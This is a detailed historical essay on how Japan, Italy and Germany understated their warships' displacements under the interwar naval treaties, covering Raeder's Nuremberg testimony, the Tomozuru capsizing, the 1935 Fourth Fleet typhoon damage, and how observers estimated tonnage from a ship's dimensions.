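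| *Bismarck* (Germany), 1936 | 35,000 | 43,300 | 24 per cent | 35,000, agreements with Britain; 45,000 from June 1938 |

Some of these figures are more reliable than others. Most of the Italian ones are converted from exact metric weights. *Littorio*'s 40,724 tonnes, for example, is 40,081 long tons. The table uses the rounded figures that reference books usually print for *Trento* and *Admiral Hipper*. The *Mogami* figures may be metric, in which case the excess was 10 per cent as designed and 30 per cent as rebuilt.

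### Additions to the *Myoko* design

The original *Myoko*-class design had a true standard displacement of exactly 10,000 long tons. In trial condition, with two-thirds of its fuel and other consumables aboard, it displaced 11,850 metric tons. According to Weapons and Warfare, its constructor, Hiraga Yuzuru, persuaded the naval staff to leave out torpedo tubes, which he thought as dangerous to the ship as to the enemy. The navy approved the design on 23 August 1923, six days after the Washington treaty came into force.

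Fujimoto Kikuo then took over the design from Hiraga. The torpedo branch got its tubes back, the staff raised the number of 4.7-inch guns from four to six, and in 1928 the navy added deckhouses for more living space. The staff calculated that these changes would add 500 metric tons, and knew this would put the ship over the limit because the design had no margin left.

*Nachi*, the first of the class to be finished, displaced 13,338 metric tons in trial condition, 1,488 more than the approved design. The staff had therefore planned about a third of the excess, and the rest came from growth during construction.

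Subtracting the design's trial load of 1,690 metric tons from *Nachi*'s trial displacement of 13,338 leaves a standard displacement of 11,648 metric tons, or about 11,460 long tons. Weapons and Warfare gives about 11,250 long tons, apparently by adding the same 12 or 13 per cent to the original 10,000. That method gives a lower figure because it increases the trial load in proportion to the ship's weight, but a heavier hull does not carry more fuel on trial.

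Japan's navy knew the result no later than the speed trials. It ran them at 12,350 metric tons, nearly 1,000 less than *Nachi* weighed in the proper trial condition. Even at that weight, only two of the four ships exceeded their designed 35.5 knots. Japan still reported the class as complying with the treaty.

The four *Takaos* followed the same pattern. Nishida (2002), in *Takao class heavy cruisers*, lists 9,850 tons standard and 12,781 tons on trial. If the trial load was about the same as in the *Myokos*, the trial figure implies a standard displacement of about 10,900 long tons. Other published figures go up to 11,350. A later refit brought *Takao* to 13,400 tons, but the treaties had expired by then.

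These false figures also affected the 1930 treaty. Japan's allowance of 108,400 tons for 8-inch cruisers included the eight *Myokos* and *Takaos* at 10,000 tons each, or 80,000 tons in total, but they weighed at least 89,000 tons. Japan thus had nearly one cruiser's worth of tonnage that the other governments had not agreed to.

### *Mogami*'s 8,500 tons

The treaty allowed Japan no more 8-inch cruisers, so its next large ones had to carry guns of 6.1 inches or less. Navypedia's *Mogami light / heavy cruisers* traces the figure of 8,500 tons to Japan's treaty allowance. Japan could build 50,955 tons of these cruisers by the end of 1936, and the naval staff wanted six. Four ships of 8,500 tons and two of 8,450 add up to 50,900. The tonnage was therefore set before anyone had shown that such a ship was possible.

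The staff then asked for fifteen 6.1-inch guns, twelve torpedo tubes, a speed of 37 knots, and magazines that could withstand 8-inch shells. These demands were stricter than those for the 10,000-ton cruisers. By 1931, when Japan laid down *Mogami*, the design had reached 9,500 tons despite extensive welding to save weight. According to Navypedia, it could never have met the declared figure.

The false figure was a way around the limit on total tonnage, since a cruiser of 9,500 tons was still within the limit for a single ship. Four cruisers of 9,500 tons would have left 12,955 tons, or about 6,500 for each of the last two. Four of 11,200 tons would have left only 6,155 tons, too little for even one more ship of the planned size.

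After one Japanese warship capsized and others suffered storm damage, the navy strengthened the *Mogamis* and added large bulges to make them more stable, which raised their displacement from 9,500 to 11,200 tons. Navypedia dates the revised design to the summer of 1936, while the 1930 treaty was still in force, but the work on all four ships ended in 1937 or 1938. By then Japan was under no tonnage limit, so its breach of the treaty was smaller than the final 32 per cent.

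The staff had also required from the start that the five triple 6.1-inch turrets be quickly replaceable with twin 8-inch ones, and Japan made the change in 1939 and 1940. The 1930 treaty classed a cruiser by the guns it carried, so a ship with 6.1-inch guns belonged in the smaller-gunned category even if larger guns would fit. The treaty's categories no longer applied by the time Japan installed the 8-inch guns. The provision for larger guns was probably lawful, unlike the declaration of 8,500 tons, but it defeated the purpose of the treaty, since Japan ended up with sixteen 8-inch cruisers from these classes and its four older ones, instead of twelve.

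### Italy's cruisers and battleships

*Trento*'s excess of about 340 tons could have been an honest mistake. American designers undershot the same limit by 900 tons, and the five naval powers reportedly tolerated an extra 300 tons after a refit. But Italy kept declaring 10,000 tons after it could weigh the ship.

The excess weight of the *Zaras* is harder to excuse. Italy began them in 1929, the year it finished *Trento*, so its designers had recent weights from a cruiser of almost the same size. The ships were still 1,330 to 1,710 tons over the limit. The Italian high command was divided between officers who wanted speed and officers who wanted armour, and the second group prevailed in the *Zaras*, which had a 150 mm armour belt against *Trento*'s 70 mm and engines of 95,000 horsepower instead of 150,000.

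Cutting 55,000 horsepower should have offset much of the armour's weight, saving about 1,260 tons if the machinery weighed as much per horsepower as that of the British cruiser *Kent*. The ships nevertheless weighed 1,000 to 1,400 tons more than *Trento*, so roughly 2,300 to 2,600 tons went into extra armour and structure. An addition that large must have been deliberate, because heavier pipes and fittings could not account for it.

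*Littorio* exceeded the limit by about 5,080 tons, or roughly 15 per cent. Britain had designed *Nelson* to the same limit in the early 1920s, with no earlier treaty battleship to learn from, and declared it 1,500 tons under. Even allowing for the water that Britain left out, designers could evidently get much closer to the limit than *Littorio* did if they wanted to. Wartime additions do not explain the excess, because *Littorio* entered service in May 1940, a month before Italy went to war. The Italian navy most likely accepted a heavier ship at the design stage.

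*Littorio* was illegal when Italy laid its keel in 1934, because the Washington treaty still bound Italy. That treaty expired two years later, and Italy joined the 1936 treaty only at the end of 1938, when the battleship limit was already 45,000 tons. The finished ship was therefore lawful, although its declared tonnage was false.

### Germany's two sets of figures

Germany understated its ships before Hitler came to power. It began *Deutschland* in 1929 under the Treaty of Versailles, whose 10,000-ton limit was older than the standard ton and did not define the unit. The usual published figures for the class rise from about 10,600 tons for *Deutschland*, already over the limit, to 12,300 for the third ship, *Admiral Graf Spee*. Donaldson (2024) argues in *Tirpitz, Treaties and Transgressions* that the London treaty of 1930 pushed Germany into bolder breaches of Versailles, which would fit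 the rising figures.

Germany had accepted the treaty unit by the time of *Scharnhorst*. On 13 November 1935 its naval attaché in London, Captain Erwin Wassner, told the Admiralty that *Scharnhorst* and *Gneisenau* would each displace 26,000 tons. The notice, summarised in Warshipsresearch's *Characteristics of German battleships Scharnhorst and Gneisenau* (2025), cites the definition in "article 6 of Treaty", evidently the London treaty of 1930, so Germany could not later claim to have used another measure.

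A German navy memorandum of 18 February 1938 compares the displacements Germany reported to Britain with the real ones. Prosecutors used it at the Nuremberg trial of Grand Admiral Erich Raeder, who had commanded the navy. Nuremberg Trials Project's *Notes in German Navy records, on the size of German battleships* reproduces most of it. The memorandum states that the true displacement of both the *Scharnhorst* and *Bismarck* classes was 20 per cent above the reported figure, according to the translation that the prosecution read to the court, available on PHDN.

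The memorandum also covers "H", a larger battleship that Germany had not yet begun, and lists three possible figures to report for it:

| Ship | True tonnage | Reported or proposed tonnage | Excess | Cut in draught, metres | Cut the hull would need, metres |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Scharnhorst* | 31,300 | 26,000 | 20 per cent | 1.05 | 1.11 |
| *Bismarck* | 41,700 | 35,000 | 19 per cent | 0.79 | 1.09 |
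| "H", first option | 56,200 | 46,850 | 20 per cent | 1.20 | 1.27 |
| "H", second option | 56,200 | 45,000 | 25 per cent | 1.45 | 1.52 |
| "H", third option | 56,200 | 43,000 | 31 per cent | 1.75 | 1.79 |

The last column shows how much higher each ship would float without the hidden weight, calculated on the assumption that the hull at the waterline fills 70 per cent of a rectangle of the ship's length and beam, as *Nelson*'s did. Except for *Bismarck*'s, the false draughts are within 7 centimetres of the result. Somebody in the navy evidently worked out a draught to match each false tonnage. The memorandum gives only one length and one beam for each ship, so the Germans seem to have reported those truthfully.

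### Raeder's defence

At Nuremberg, Raeder admitted that the figures broke the agreement with Britain, but claimed that the navy had reported only the original design figures and that the ships had grown heavier during building. Battleship Bismarck Website's *Grossadmiral Raeder Testimony at the Nuremberg Trials* reproduces his explanation. He said Germany expected to have very few battleships and wanted them to be as hard to sink as possible, so the navy divided the hulls into more compartments, which took a great deal of extra steel. He added that its designers had not built a heavy warship for many years and had to keep sending the yards new orders.

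Part of this is believable. Donaldson describes survivability as a long-standing priority of German battleship design. Raeder also had a practical reason to dislike extra weight, because Germany's river mouths were too shallow for deep ships. *Scharnhorst*'s reported 26,000 tons also matches what Raeder said he had expected in 1934, when he first discussed enlarging the design with Hitler.

But extra compartments cannot account for the whole difference. The memorandum put *Bismarck* 6,700 tons (about 6,800 metric tonnes) above the figure given to Britain. The finished ship's entire hull structure and fittings weighed 11,902 tonnes, so if Raeder was right, more than half of that weight would have been added later.

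The figures for "H" are harder for Raeder to explain, because a ship that nobody had begun to build could not have grown during construction. The first option, 46,850 tons, is almost exactly the true figure divided by 1.2, which looks like a rule for reporting tonnage rather than an old estimate. According to the memorandum, one section of the naval command advised against reporting more than Britain, Russia or Japan were likely to publish, so that nobody could hold Germany responsible for an arms race. Japan had refused to disclose its plans only six days earlier.

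The British prosecutor, Sir David Maxwell-Fyfe, asked why Germany had not told Britain that the ships had come out 20 per cent heavier. Raeder replied, "I cannot tell you that today." When shown the sentence about an arms race, he said that it concerned a future date and that the navy had not wanted to seem to be increasing the offensive power of its ships. The question was fair, because the agreement of July 1937 required final figures within a month of a ship's completion. That duty applied to *Gneisenau* in 1938 and *Scharnhorst* in early 1939. *Bismarck* entered service in 1940, after Germany had stopped exchanging information.

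Raeder's claim that Germany did not exceed its total battleship allowance of 183,750 tons is better supported. His side put the three older armoured ships at about 34,000 tons, and the memorandum's true tonnages for the four new battleships add up to 146,000, for a total of 180,000. Even with *Bismarck* and its sister *Tirpitz* at 43,300 tons each, the total would have been only about 183,200. But on the reported figures Germany seemed to have over 31,000 tons left, so the British could have expected it to build almost one more battleship within the agreement, when it had in fact used nearly all its tonnage.

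Germany's 35 per cent share of Britain's 8-inch cruiser tonnage was 51,380 tons, enough for five ships of 10,000 tons. It planned five *Admiral Hippers*, which would have totalled 70,000 tons at their real weight, but finished only three. Naval Gazing's *Interwar Naval Diplomacy* (2019) treats the 1935 agreement as binding Germany to the size limits of the Washington and London treaties, which made each of these ships about 4,000 tons too heavy.

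### Why *Yamato* does not belong in the table

When Japan laid down *Yamato* in November 1937, the treaties that bound it had expired, so no limit applied to the ship and Japan did not have to report its displacement to any government. The treaties had restricted building ships but not designing them, and Osprey Publishing notes that they had "no prospect for their renewal", so Japan's designers could plan for their expiry.

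Japan went to great lengths to hide the weight of *Yamato*, which was nearly twice the old battleship limit, but keeping a weight secret is different from declaring a false one. Japan broke no treaty by building *Yamato* 25,000 tons over the old limit, though it did break one with *Mogami*, which was 1,000 tons over the limit for its type.

### Overweight battleships in other navies

British and American treaty battleships also exceeded 35,000 tons when finished. Published figures for Britain's *King George V* class are around 39,000 tons, 11 or 12 per cent over, and the American *Massachusetts* came to 37,970 tons, 8 per cent over. *King George V* is not far from *Littorio* if only the finished weights are compared.

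Britain laid down *King George V* in 1937 and completed it in December 1940. By then the limit had risen to 45,000 tons, and the outbreak of war had allowed Britain to suspend its obligations. The United States was not at war when it laid down *Massachusetts* in 1939, but the higher limit already applied. Both navies were therefore free to add anti-aircraft guns and other equipment as they learned from the fighting. Virtually all the treaty battleships finished overweight for this reason, according to a comment from Naval Gazing on its article about the Washington treaty.

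A fair comparison would use the weight each navy expected when it laid the keel, because the treaty controlled that figure. The German memorandum gives roughly this figure for *Bismarck*, though it dates from about a year and a half after building began. It puts the ship at 41,700 tons, well over the limit, months before Britain, the United States and France raised that limit.

### What the extra tons bought

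The *Zaras* benefited the most from their excess tonnage. Their armour belt was 150 mm thick, compared with 110 mm on the French *Algérie*, which kept to 10,000 tons and had the same number of 8-inch guns and nearly the same speed. An opponent who trusted the *Zaras*' declared displacement would have underestimated how hard they were to damage.

Much of Japan's extra weight gave the ships no advantage. The 500 metric tons that the staff deliberately added to the *Myokos* went into torpedoes, guns and cabins. The other 988 metric tons made the ships sit deeper, leaving only about 6 feet of the armour belt above water amidships. In the *Mogamis*, the last 1,700 tons went mostly into fixing the faults of a hull that had been too light, and the ships lost 2 knots.

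*Admiral Hipper* had the largest excess in the table but gained little in guns or armour from it. It carried eight 8-inch guns and a belt about 80 mm thick on 14,000 tons, while the American *New Orleans* class carried nine such guns and thicker armour on less than 10,000. German high-pressure steam machinery was supposed to save weight, but the ship was still 40 per cent too heavy.

*Bismarck* also had less firepower than *Massachusetts*, despite being more than 5,000 tons heavier. Its eight 15-inch guns fired about 14,100 pounds of shell in one salvo, while the nine 16-inch guns of *Massachusetts* fired 24,300. *Bismarck* was about 3 knots faster, and its wide beam made it a steady gun platform that was hard to sink. But the comparison suggests that a skilled design team with 35,000 tons could do better than a less practised one with 43,000.

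Naval Gazing argues that the treaties were useful even against governments that cheated. A nominally 10,000-ton cruiser that displaced 12,000 tons was a stronger opponent than it should have been, but without a limit its builder might have produced a 20,000-ton ship with 10-inch guns. That seems right for the cruisers of the 1920s. Japan and Italy had to keep their ships looking like treaty cruisers, with 8-inch guns and a plausible length, which restrained them even when they exceeded the tonnage limit.

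### Whether 30 per cent could be hidden

In another comment, Naval Gazing suggests that a navy could easily report a false draught and hide "maybe 30%" of excess weight, a figure given without a source, but that cheating beyond that would become increasingly obvious.

Even larger understatements seem to have persisted in American wartime publications. The Division of Naval Intelligence's *Atago Class* (October 1942) still listed *Takao* and its sister *Atago* at 9,850 tons. If *Takao*'s refitted displacement was 13,400 tons, the real figure was 36 per cent higher. A wartime table on Lone Sentry lists the *Mogami*-class cruisers *Suzuya* and *Kumano* at 8,500 tons, but Navypedia puts them at 12,000 after they received their 8-inch guns, about 40 per cent more.

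These publications do not prove that American intelligence officers believed the figures. They were meant to help sailors and airmen recognise ships, for which tonnage hardly mattered, and a compiler with no better number would have printed the official one. But the Division of Naval Intelligence's *Nachi Class* also gets the torpedo armament wrong, giving the *Myokos* eight 21-inch tubes when the ships had been completed with twelve 24-inch ones. If the Americans could mistake the size of a weapon mounted on the ship's side, they could probably also have missed 1,500 tons of displacement.

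The German figures support the same conclusion. The third option for "H" would have hidden 31 per cent, so German officers thought a gap of that size at least worth considering. They could hide that much by misstating only the draught. A much larger gap would have required falsifying the length or beam as well, and an observer could check those from a photograph or a dockside. Raeder agreed in court that any foreign expert who sighted *Scharnhorst* would have seen that a supposed 10,000-ton ship had become one of 26,000.

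Thirty per cent is therefore a reasonable estimate of how much excess tonnage a false draught could hide, but not a firm limit, since *Admiral Hipper* was 40 per cent over its declared tonnage. Japan kept foreigners away from its ships, so it could understate their tonnage by more than a navy whose cruisers regularly visited foreign ports.

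## The Tomozuru capsizing and the Fourth Fleet Incident

Some of the excess weight in Japanese ships came from repairs. The navy had lightened its hulls to carry more guns and torpedoes, and two accidents showed that it had gone too far. The torpedo boat *Tomozuru* capsized in March 1934 because it was top-heavy, and in September 1935 a typhoon tore the bows off two destroyers because their hulls were too weak. The navy had to add weight to correct each fault.

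### What keeps a ship upright

A ship's weight acts downwards through its centre of gravity. The water pushes upwards through the centre of buoyancy, the centre of the underwater part of the hull. When the ship leans, more of the hull goes under on the low side, so the centre of buoyancy moves that way and the upward push turns the ship back upright.

A vertical line through the new centre of buoyancy crosses the ship's centreline at a point that naval architects call the metacentre. The metacentric height is the distance from the centre of gravity up to that point. For small angles it determines how strongly the ship rights itself:

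righting moment = displacement × metacentric height × sine of the angle of heel

A 600-ton boat with a metacentric height of 0.6 metres, heeled by 10 degrees, has a righting moment of 600 × 0.6 × 0.174, or about 63 ton-metres. Raising the centre of gravity by 30 centimetres halves both the metacentric height and the righting moment, and each roll takes about 40 per cent longer. The formula does not hold at larger angles. Once the edge of the deck goes under, the righting moment shrinks, and beyond a certain angle the boat turns over.

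Guns affect stability through their height as well as their weight. Raising a 20-ton gun mounting by 3 metres lifts the centre of gravity of a 600-ton boat by 20 × 3 ÷ 600, or 10 centimetres. In a 10,000-ton cruiser, the same change raises it by 6 millimetres.

Saving weight to meet a tonnage limit can make a ship more top-heavy, because much of the hull and machinery lies low in the ship. If a designer removes 30 tons from the bottom of a 600-ton boat and adds 30 tons of weapons 6 metres higher, the displacement stays the same but the centre of gravity rises by 30 centimetres. Fuel also lies low, so a ship usually becomes less stable as it burns it. The treaty's standard condition, with full ammunition and no fuel, is therefore close to the ship's least stable condition.

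### The loss of *Tomozuru*

In 1931 the Japanese navy planned destroyers of 1,400 tons and 1,000 tons. The larger design became the *Hatsuharu* class. The navy had too little destroyer tonnage left under the London treaty for the smaller design, so it dropped it and ordered torpedo boats small enough for the 600-ton exemption. *Capsize of torpedo boat Tomozuru*, an entry in the Failure Knowledge Database, a Japanese collection of engineering accidents, lists the navy's requirements for these boats as three 5-inch guns, four torpedo tubes, a speed of 30 knots and a range of 3,000 miles.

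The designers used welding and light alloys to keep the planned standard displacement down to 527 tons. But the guns' enclosed, destroyer-style mountings were heavier than expected, and the hull stood high out of the water to keep the deck dry. Weapons made up 22.7 per cent of the displacement, according to Navypedia's *Tomozuru torpedo boats*.

Problems with weight and stability were already clear in the first boat of the class, *Chidori*. The yard at Maizuru should have weighed materials and equipment as they went aboard, but it checked the total only after the launch in April 1933. The boat was 30 tons too heavy, and its centre of gravity was 30 centimetres higher than planned. Published figures for the excess weight go as high as 90 tons, which would have put the boat over the 600-ton limit if all of it counted towards standard displacement.

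Maizuru reported that the boat was not stable enough, and the navy decided to deal with the problem after the trials. That autumn *Chidori* turned at 28 knots with 15 degrees of rudder and heeled more than 30 degrees. The crew called off the next test, at 35 degrees of rudder, as too dangerous. The yard then fitted bulges along the sides. Bulges make a ship more stable because the height of the metacentre above the centre of buoyancy depends on the cube of the ship's width at the waterline, so making a ship 10 per cent wider increases that height by up to a third. With the bulges, *Chidori* heeled only 20 degrees in the full turn. It also passed a heavy-weather test in the Sea of Japan, in winds of 15 metres a second, and the navy accepted it.

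*Tomozuru*, completed on 24 February 1934, had the same bulges. At 1 a.m. on 12 March it left the Sasebo area with *Chidori* for a practice attack on the light cruiser *Tatsuta*. The weather worsened, and the flotilla abandoned the exercise at 3.25. On the way back *Tomozuru* rolled so hard that its radio fell off the desk and broke. The crew signalled by lamp until 4.12, when the light went out.

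Searchers found the boat that afternoon, upside down but afloat, and *Tatsuta* towed it to Sasebo with men alive inside. Rescuers pumped in air and passed liquid food to them before docking the boat. Of a crew of about 113, a hundred died, including the captain. The first reports abroad were confused. The Evening Post's *All Hands Lost* (1934) reported that *Tomozuru* had capsized in fog while already under tow, with no survivors.

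An inquiry under Admiral Nomura Kichisaburo reported on 2 April that the main cause was a lack of stability. The boat had been carrying all its torpedoes but little fuel or water, so it was close to the treaty's standard condition and less stable than *Chidori* had been on trial. Its centre of gravity was more than 1.3 metres above the waterline, and it probably could not recover from a heel of 50 degrees. The waves came from behind and to one side. Because the boat was moving with them, it met them less often than it would have met waves from ahead. Their timing nearly matched its slow roll, so each wave added to the roll left by the last.

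### The typhoon of September 1935

The navy had begun to correct its top-heavy ships when it held large manoeuvres in 1935, for which it assembled a temporary opposing force that included the Fourth Fleet. On 26 September this force met a typhoon about 250 miles off the north-east coast of Japan's main island.

The waves broke the bows off the destroyers *Hatsuyuki* and *Yugiri* forward of their bridges. They also smashed the bridge of the destroyer *Mutsuki* and crushed the front of the carrier *Ryujo*'s bridge. The submarine depot ship *Taigei*, which had an all-welded hull, heeled more than 50 degrees and took in water that disabled an electric motor. Rivets worked loose amidships in the heavy cruiser *Myoko*. Kobayashi's *The 4th Fleet incident* concludes that the storm damaged every ship in it to some degree.

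Fifty-one men were in the two lost bows. The Auckland Star's *Fierce Typhoon* (1935), a report from Tokyo, listed one sailor killed and 54 swept overboard, but attributed the losses to a collision between four destroyers and an aircraft carrier. The navy kept the real cause, its repairs and even its weather records secret.

*Hatsuyuki* and *Yugiri* belonged to the *Fubuki* class, which had served for seven years without serious trouble. When a ship has a wave crest under each end and a trough in the middle, its hull sags, which compresses the deck plates. The plates on the two destroyers wrinkled. As the ships pitched, the wrinkles opened and closed until they cracked and the bows broke off.

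Designers everywhere calculated this bending for a standard wave as long as the ship, with a height one-twentieth of its length. For a *Fubuki*, about 115 metres long at the waterline, this wave was nearly 6 metres high. But the cruiser *Nachi*, in the same storm, recorded waves 100 to 150 metres long and 10 to 15 metres high, about twice as steep as the standard. Investigators calculated that doubling the steepness raised the stress in a *Fubuki* by 45 per cent amidships and by 69 per cent near the bow, enough to break a bow with a safety margin of 60 per cent under the standard wave.

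The waves were large but not extraordinary. The investigators expected winds of 40 metres a second about ten times a year near Japan, and estimated that these would raise average waves 180 metres long and 11 to 14 metres high. The steepness of such waves, about one in 13 to one in 16, is less than that of *Nachi*'s waves but still greater than the designers' standard.

The hull was also weakest where the extra stress was greatest. In most ships the long stiffeners keep much of their thickness towards the ends, so the stress there is low. The *Fubuki* designers thinned the stiffeners in proportion to the expected load, which saved weight but made the stress at the ends as high as amidships. The high, flared bow added to the strain because waves pushed it up hard when it plunged into them. The ships had also grown considerably heavier than designed. If the builders had carried the midship strength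 further forward, the bows would probably have held.

The navy had missed a warning here too. In July 1935, slight wrinkles of the same kind appeared in another ship of the class, *Murakumo*, after a fast run in a heavy sea. An officer who examined the ship at Yokosuka blamed a serious lack of strength and advised the navy to reconsider sending these destroyers on the manoeuvres. According to Kobayashi, the officer's superior rejected the advice for fear of embarrassing the authorities, and the navy reinforced only *Murakumo*.

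### *Mogami* and the evidence on welding

The cruiser *Mogami* was two months old when the typhoon struck. According to Kobayashi, its welded bow had been wrinkled since construction. In the storm the wrinkles grew, and the main structure began to fail. The crew heard strange noises near the main guns and felt the bow shake violently. Lippman adds in a Warfare History Network article that the hull had warped so badly that the gun turrets could not turn.

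A gun turret rotates on a ring of rollers that must stay almost perfectly flat, so a slight bend in the hull can disable the guns without sinking the ship. Welding makes this more likely because the metal shrinks as it cools, which can warp thin plates before the ship goes to sea.

Kobayashi does not consider welding the direct cause of the Fourth Fleet's losses. But the inquiry found that ships with welded main structures were often weaker than they should have been, and that builders had used welding widely before they understood it. The navy went back to riveting the joints that were critical to a hull's strength, which gave up some of the weight that welding had saved.

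### The repairs and the weight they added

After *Tomozuru* capsized, the navy drew up separate alterations for each type of ship and reconsidered every design under construction. *Tomozuru* went back into service. The yard replaced its three 5-inch guns with 4.7-inch guns in lighter mountings, removed two of the four torpedo tubes and lowered the bridge by one level. This took out more than 60 tons of armament, but the yard added 98 tons of solid ballast in the bottom. If the weapons had stood about 3 metres above the centre of gravity and the ballast lay about the same distance below it, the two changes lowered the centre of gravity by roughly 80 centimetres, with the ballast accounting for about three-fifths of that.

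The *Hatsuharu*-class destroyers had rolled dangerously on trial before the *Tomozuru* accident. According to Navypedia's *Hatsuharu destroyers*, the navy removed one of their three triple torpedo mountings, moved the high forward gun to the stern, cut down the superstructure, funnels and masts, and eventually added 84 tons of ballast. Their speed fell from 36.5 to 33.3 knots.

After the typhoon the navy strengthened its ships' hulls. Workers stripped most of the plates and decks from many small ships, lifted off the bridges, and propped them on logs while they reinforced the structure underneath. Rear Admiral Fukuda Keiji led the work with Hiraga, who was by then a professor at the University of Tokyo. The staff had overloaded Hiraga's original *Myoko* design a decade earlier. The navy finished most of the work by the end of 1936 and the rest by the end of 1938.

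These are the standard displacements before and after the repairs, in tons. The "before" figure for *Mogami* is its design weight.

| | Published | Before | After | Excess over published figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Tomozuru* | 527 | 535 | 600 | 2 per cent, then 14 |
| *Hatsuharu* class | 1,368 | 1,490 | 1,715 | 9 per cent, then 25 |
| *Mogami* | 8,500 | 9,500 | 11,200 | 12 per cent, then 32 |

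At full load, *Tomozuru* rose from 737 tons to 815 and the *Hatsuharus* from 1,900 to 2,240. The published figure for the *Hatsuharus*, 1,368 tons, comes from *Hatsuharu Class*, a page in an American wartime recognition manual. The page describes how Japan had moved the gun and cut down the bridge to improve stability, but still gives the old figure, presumably because Japan never announced a new one.

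The repairs increased the ships' treaty tonnage because permanent ballast, thicker plates and bulges all count towards standard displacement. Removing guns offset only part of the increase. The *Hatsuharus* also received an automatic system that let seawater into the fuel tanks as the oil ran down, which kept weight low in the hull. The water replaced fuel, so it added nothing to the declared figure.

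The added weight also created legal problems. The London treaty allowed a navy only 16 per cent of its destroyer tonnage in ships above 1,500 tons, and Japan's *Fubukis* already exceeded that share, so its new destroyers had to stay below 1,500 tons. The repaired *Hatsuharus* exceeded that limit by about 215 tons. Rebuilding also raised the *Fubukis* from about 1,750 tons to 2,050. An extra 300 tons in each of twenty such ships comes to 6,000 tons, equal to four 1,500-ton destroyers. Japan added much of this weight during the treaty's last year or after it expired, so it is hard to say how much of it broke the treaty.

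The navy had planned twenty torpedo boats like *Tomozuru* but built only four. In place of the rest it designed the *Otori* class, with three 4.7-inch guns, three torpedo tubes and about the same speed as *Tomozuru* originally had. These boats displaced about 840 tons, 40 per cent above the limit for the exemption that had led the navy to build the type.

### Treaty, staff or welding

Kobayashi names the Washington limits as one reason for the weak hulls, but this is unconvincing for the two destroyers that lost their bows. The Washington treaty did not limit destroyers, and Japan laid down *Hatsuyuki* in 1927, three years before the London treaty limited them. The Washington treaty may have had an indirect effect, since a navy held to three-fifths of the American battleship tonnage had reason to want unusually powerful destroyers. But it did not prevent Japan from making a *Fubuki* 100 tons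 heavier and giving it a stronger bow.

The treaty played a larger part in the *Tomozuru* capsizing, because Japan built torpedo boats of this type only to make up for its shortage of destroyer tonnage. Even so, by Navypedia's figure the original boat was about 65 tons under the exemption's limit, and the designers could have used that weight for ballast. The repaired boat was stable at 600 tons, still just inside the limit. A safe torpedo boat was therefore possible under the treaty, but not with the guns and torpedoes the staff wanted. French and Italian boats built to the same exemption carried considerably less armament.

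The staff who made these demands and the designers who agreed to them therefore deserve most of the blame. Failure Knowledge Database reaches much the same conclusion about *Tomozuru*. *Chidori*'s trials and *Murakumo*'s deck had given the navy evidence of both faults before anyone died, but it chose a limited remedy each time.

The US Navy also had trouble with light or top-heavy ships. In December 1944 a typhoon off the Philippines capsized three destroyers, *Hull*, *Monaghan* and *Spence*, whose captains had kept their fuel tanks empty so that they could refuel. About 800 men died across the fleet. *Hull* and *Monaghan* dated from the treaty years, but *Spence* was a larger wartime design under no tonnage limit.

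Immature welding was a minor factor in the two fatal accidents. Welding helped designers lighten *Tomozuru*'s hull, but a soundly riveted hull of the same weight would have been just as top-heavy. In *Mogami*, immature welding was probably a main cause of the distortion. But the staff had wanted fifteen guns and 37 knots from a cruiser of 8,500 tons, which gave the designers a strong reason to rely on a method their shipyards had not yet mastered.

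## How foreign navies estimated a ship's displacement from outside

Japan never announced the weight it added to its ships after the accidents of 1934 and 1935. Foreign navies had to estimate these ships' real displacement from outside, usually from their dimensions. Such estimates often showed that a declared figure was doubtful, but seldom how far off it was.

### Working back from the dimensions

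Foreign navies' basic method was the check a foreign designer could make on declared dimensions. They multiplied length, beam and draught in feet by the block coefficient (the fraction of a box with those dimensions that the hull fills), then divided by 35 to get the displacement in long tons.

*Bismarck* was 792.5 feet long at the waterline and 118.1 feet wide. According to NavWeaps, Germany reported a draught of 25 feet 11 inches, but the true draught at standard displacement was 28.54 feet. A box of seawater with the reported draught weighs about 69,300 tons, and one with the true draught about 76,300. At the reported draught, a displacement of 35,000 tons meant that the hull filled 50.5 per cent of its box. At the true draught and the 41,673 tons that NavWeaps gives for the ship, it filled 54.6 per cent. (The itemised list of weights comes to about 1,600 tons more.)

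| Block coefficient | Tons at the reported draught | Tons at the true draught |
|---|---|---|
| 0.505 | 35,000 | 38,500 |
| 0.546 | 37,800 | 41,700 |
| 0.58 | 40,200 | 44,300 |

An error of one foot in the draught changes the estimated displacement by nearly 1,500 tons, and an error of 0.01 in the coefficient changes it by about 700. An outsider could easily make both errors at once.

The real hull was narrower near the bottom, so its block coefficient fell as it floated higher. Battleship Bismarck Website's *Bismarck Technical Characteristics* gives the hull's waterline area as 5,740 square metres, so each additional 147 tons or so sank the ship by an inch. At the reported draught it would have displaced about 37,000 tons. The false draught hid some 4,600 tons of the excess, and hiding the other 2,000 depended on foreigners believing that the hull was finer than it was.

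Accounts of *Bismarck* disagree about its draught even though the ship's records are available. Battleship Bismarck Website gives a standard draught of 9.33 metres, about 0.6 metres more than NavWeaps does. NavWeaps lists 9.30 metres for the heavier design condition, so Battleship Bismarck Website has probably mislabelled the design draught as standard. A foreign navy that confused the two conditions would have misjudged the ship's displacement by about 3,600 tons.

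### What an observer could see

An observer could measure a ship's length from a side-on photograph that also showed something of known size, and its beam from a view ahead of the ship. Anyone close enough could count the guns, and another ship could measure its speed at sea.

Draught was harder to estimate, since the marks on the hull were of little use to a visitor who did not know the ship's load. A photograph could show the freeboard, the height of the deck above the water. *Bismarck*'s hull was 15 metres deep from keel to upper deck, so a freeboard of 5.67 metres meant a draught of 9.33 metres. But an outsider could see the hull's full depth only before launching or in a dry dock, since most of it was otherwise under water.

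Armour was almost impossible to judge from outside, although it made up 43 per cent of *Bismarck*'s standard displacement. An extra inch of steel on a deck 560 feet long and 110 feet wide, roughly the dimensions of that ship's armoured part, weighs about 1,100 tons. The only difference visible in a photograph would be that the ship floated about 8 inches deeper.

### Attachés, shipyards and constructors

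Little of this work required spies. *Naval Intelligence*, a popular account in Shipping Wonders of the World, claims that some of the most valuable intelligence came from methods unrelated to espionage. It attributes most of Britain's knowledge of German naval movements in the First World War to expert analysis.

Naval attachés, the officers a navy posted to its embassies, were a regular source of information. They also delivered the official declarations, as Captain Wassner did for Germany in London. Diplomats in port cities could watch ships being built, and foreign warships sometimes visited ports where the host navy could look at them closely. But attachés depended heavily on what the host government let them see, and it was hard to estimate a ship's finished weight from a shipyard report on its unfinished hull.

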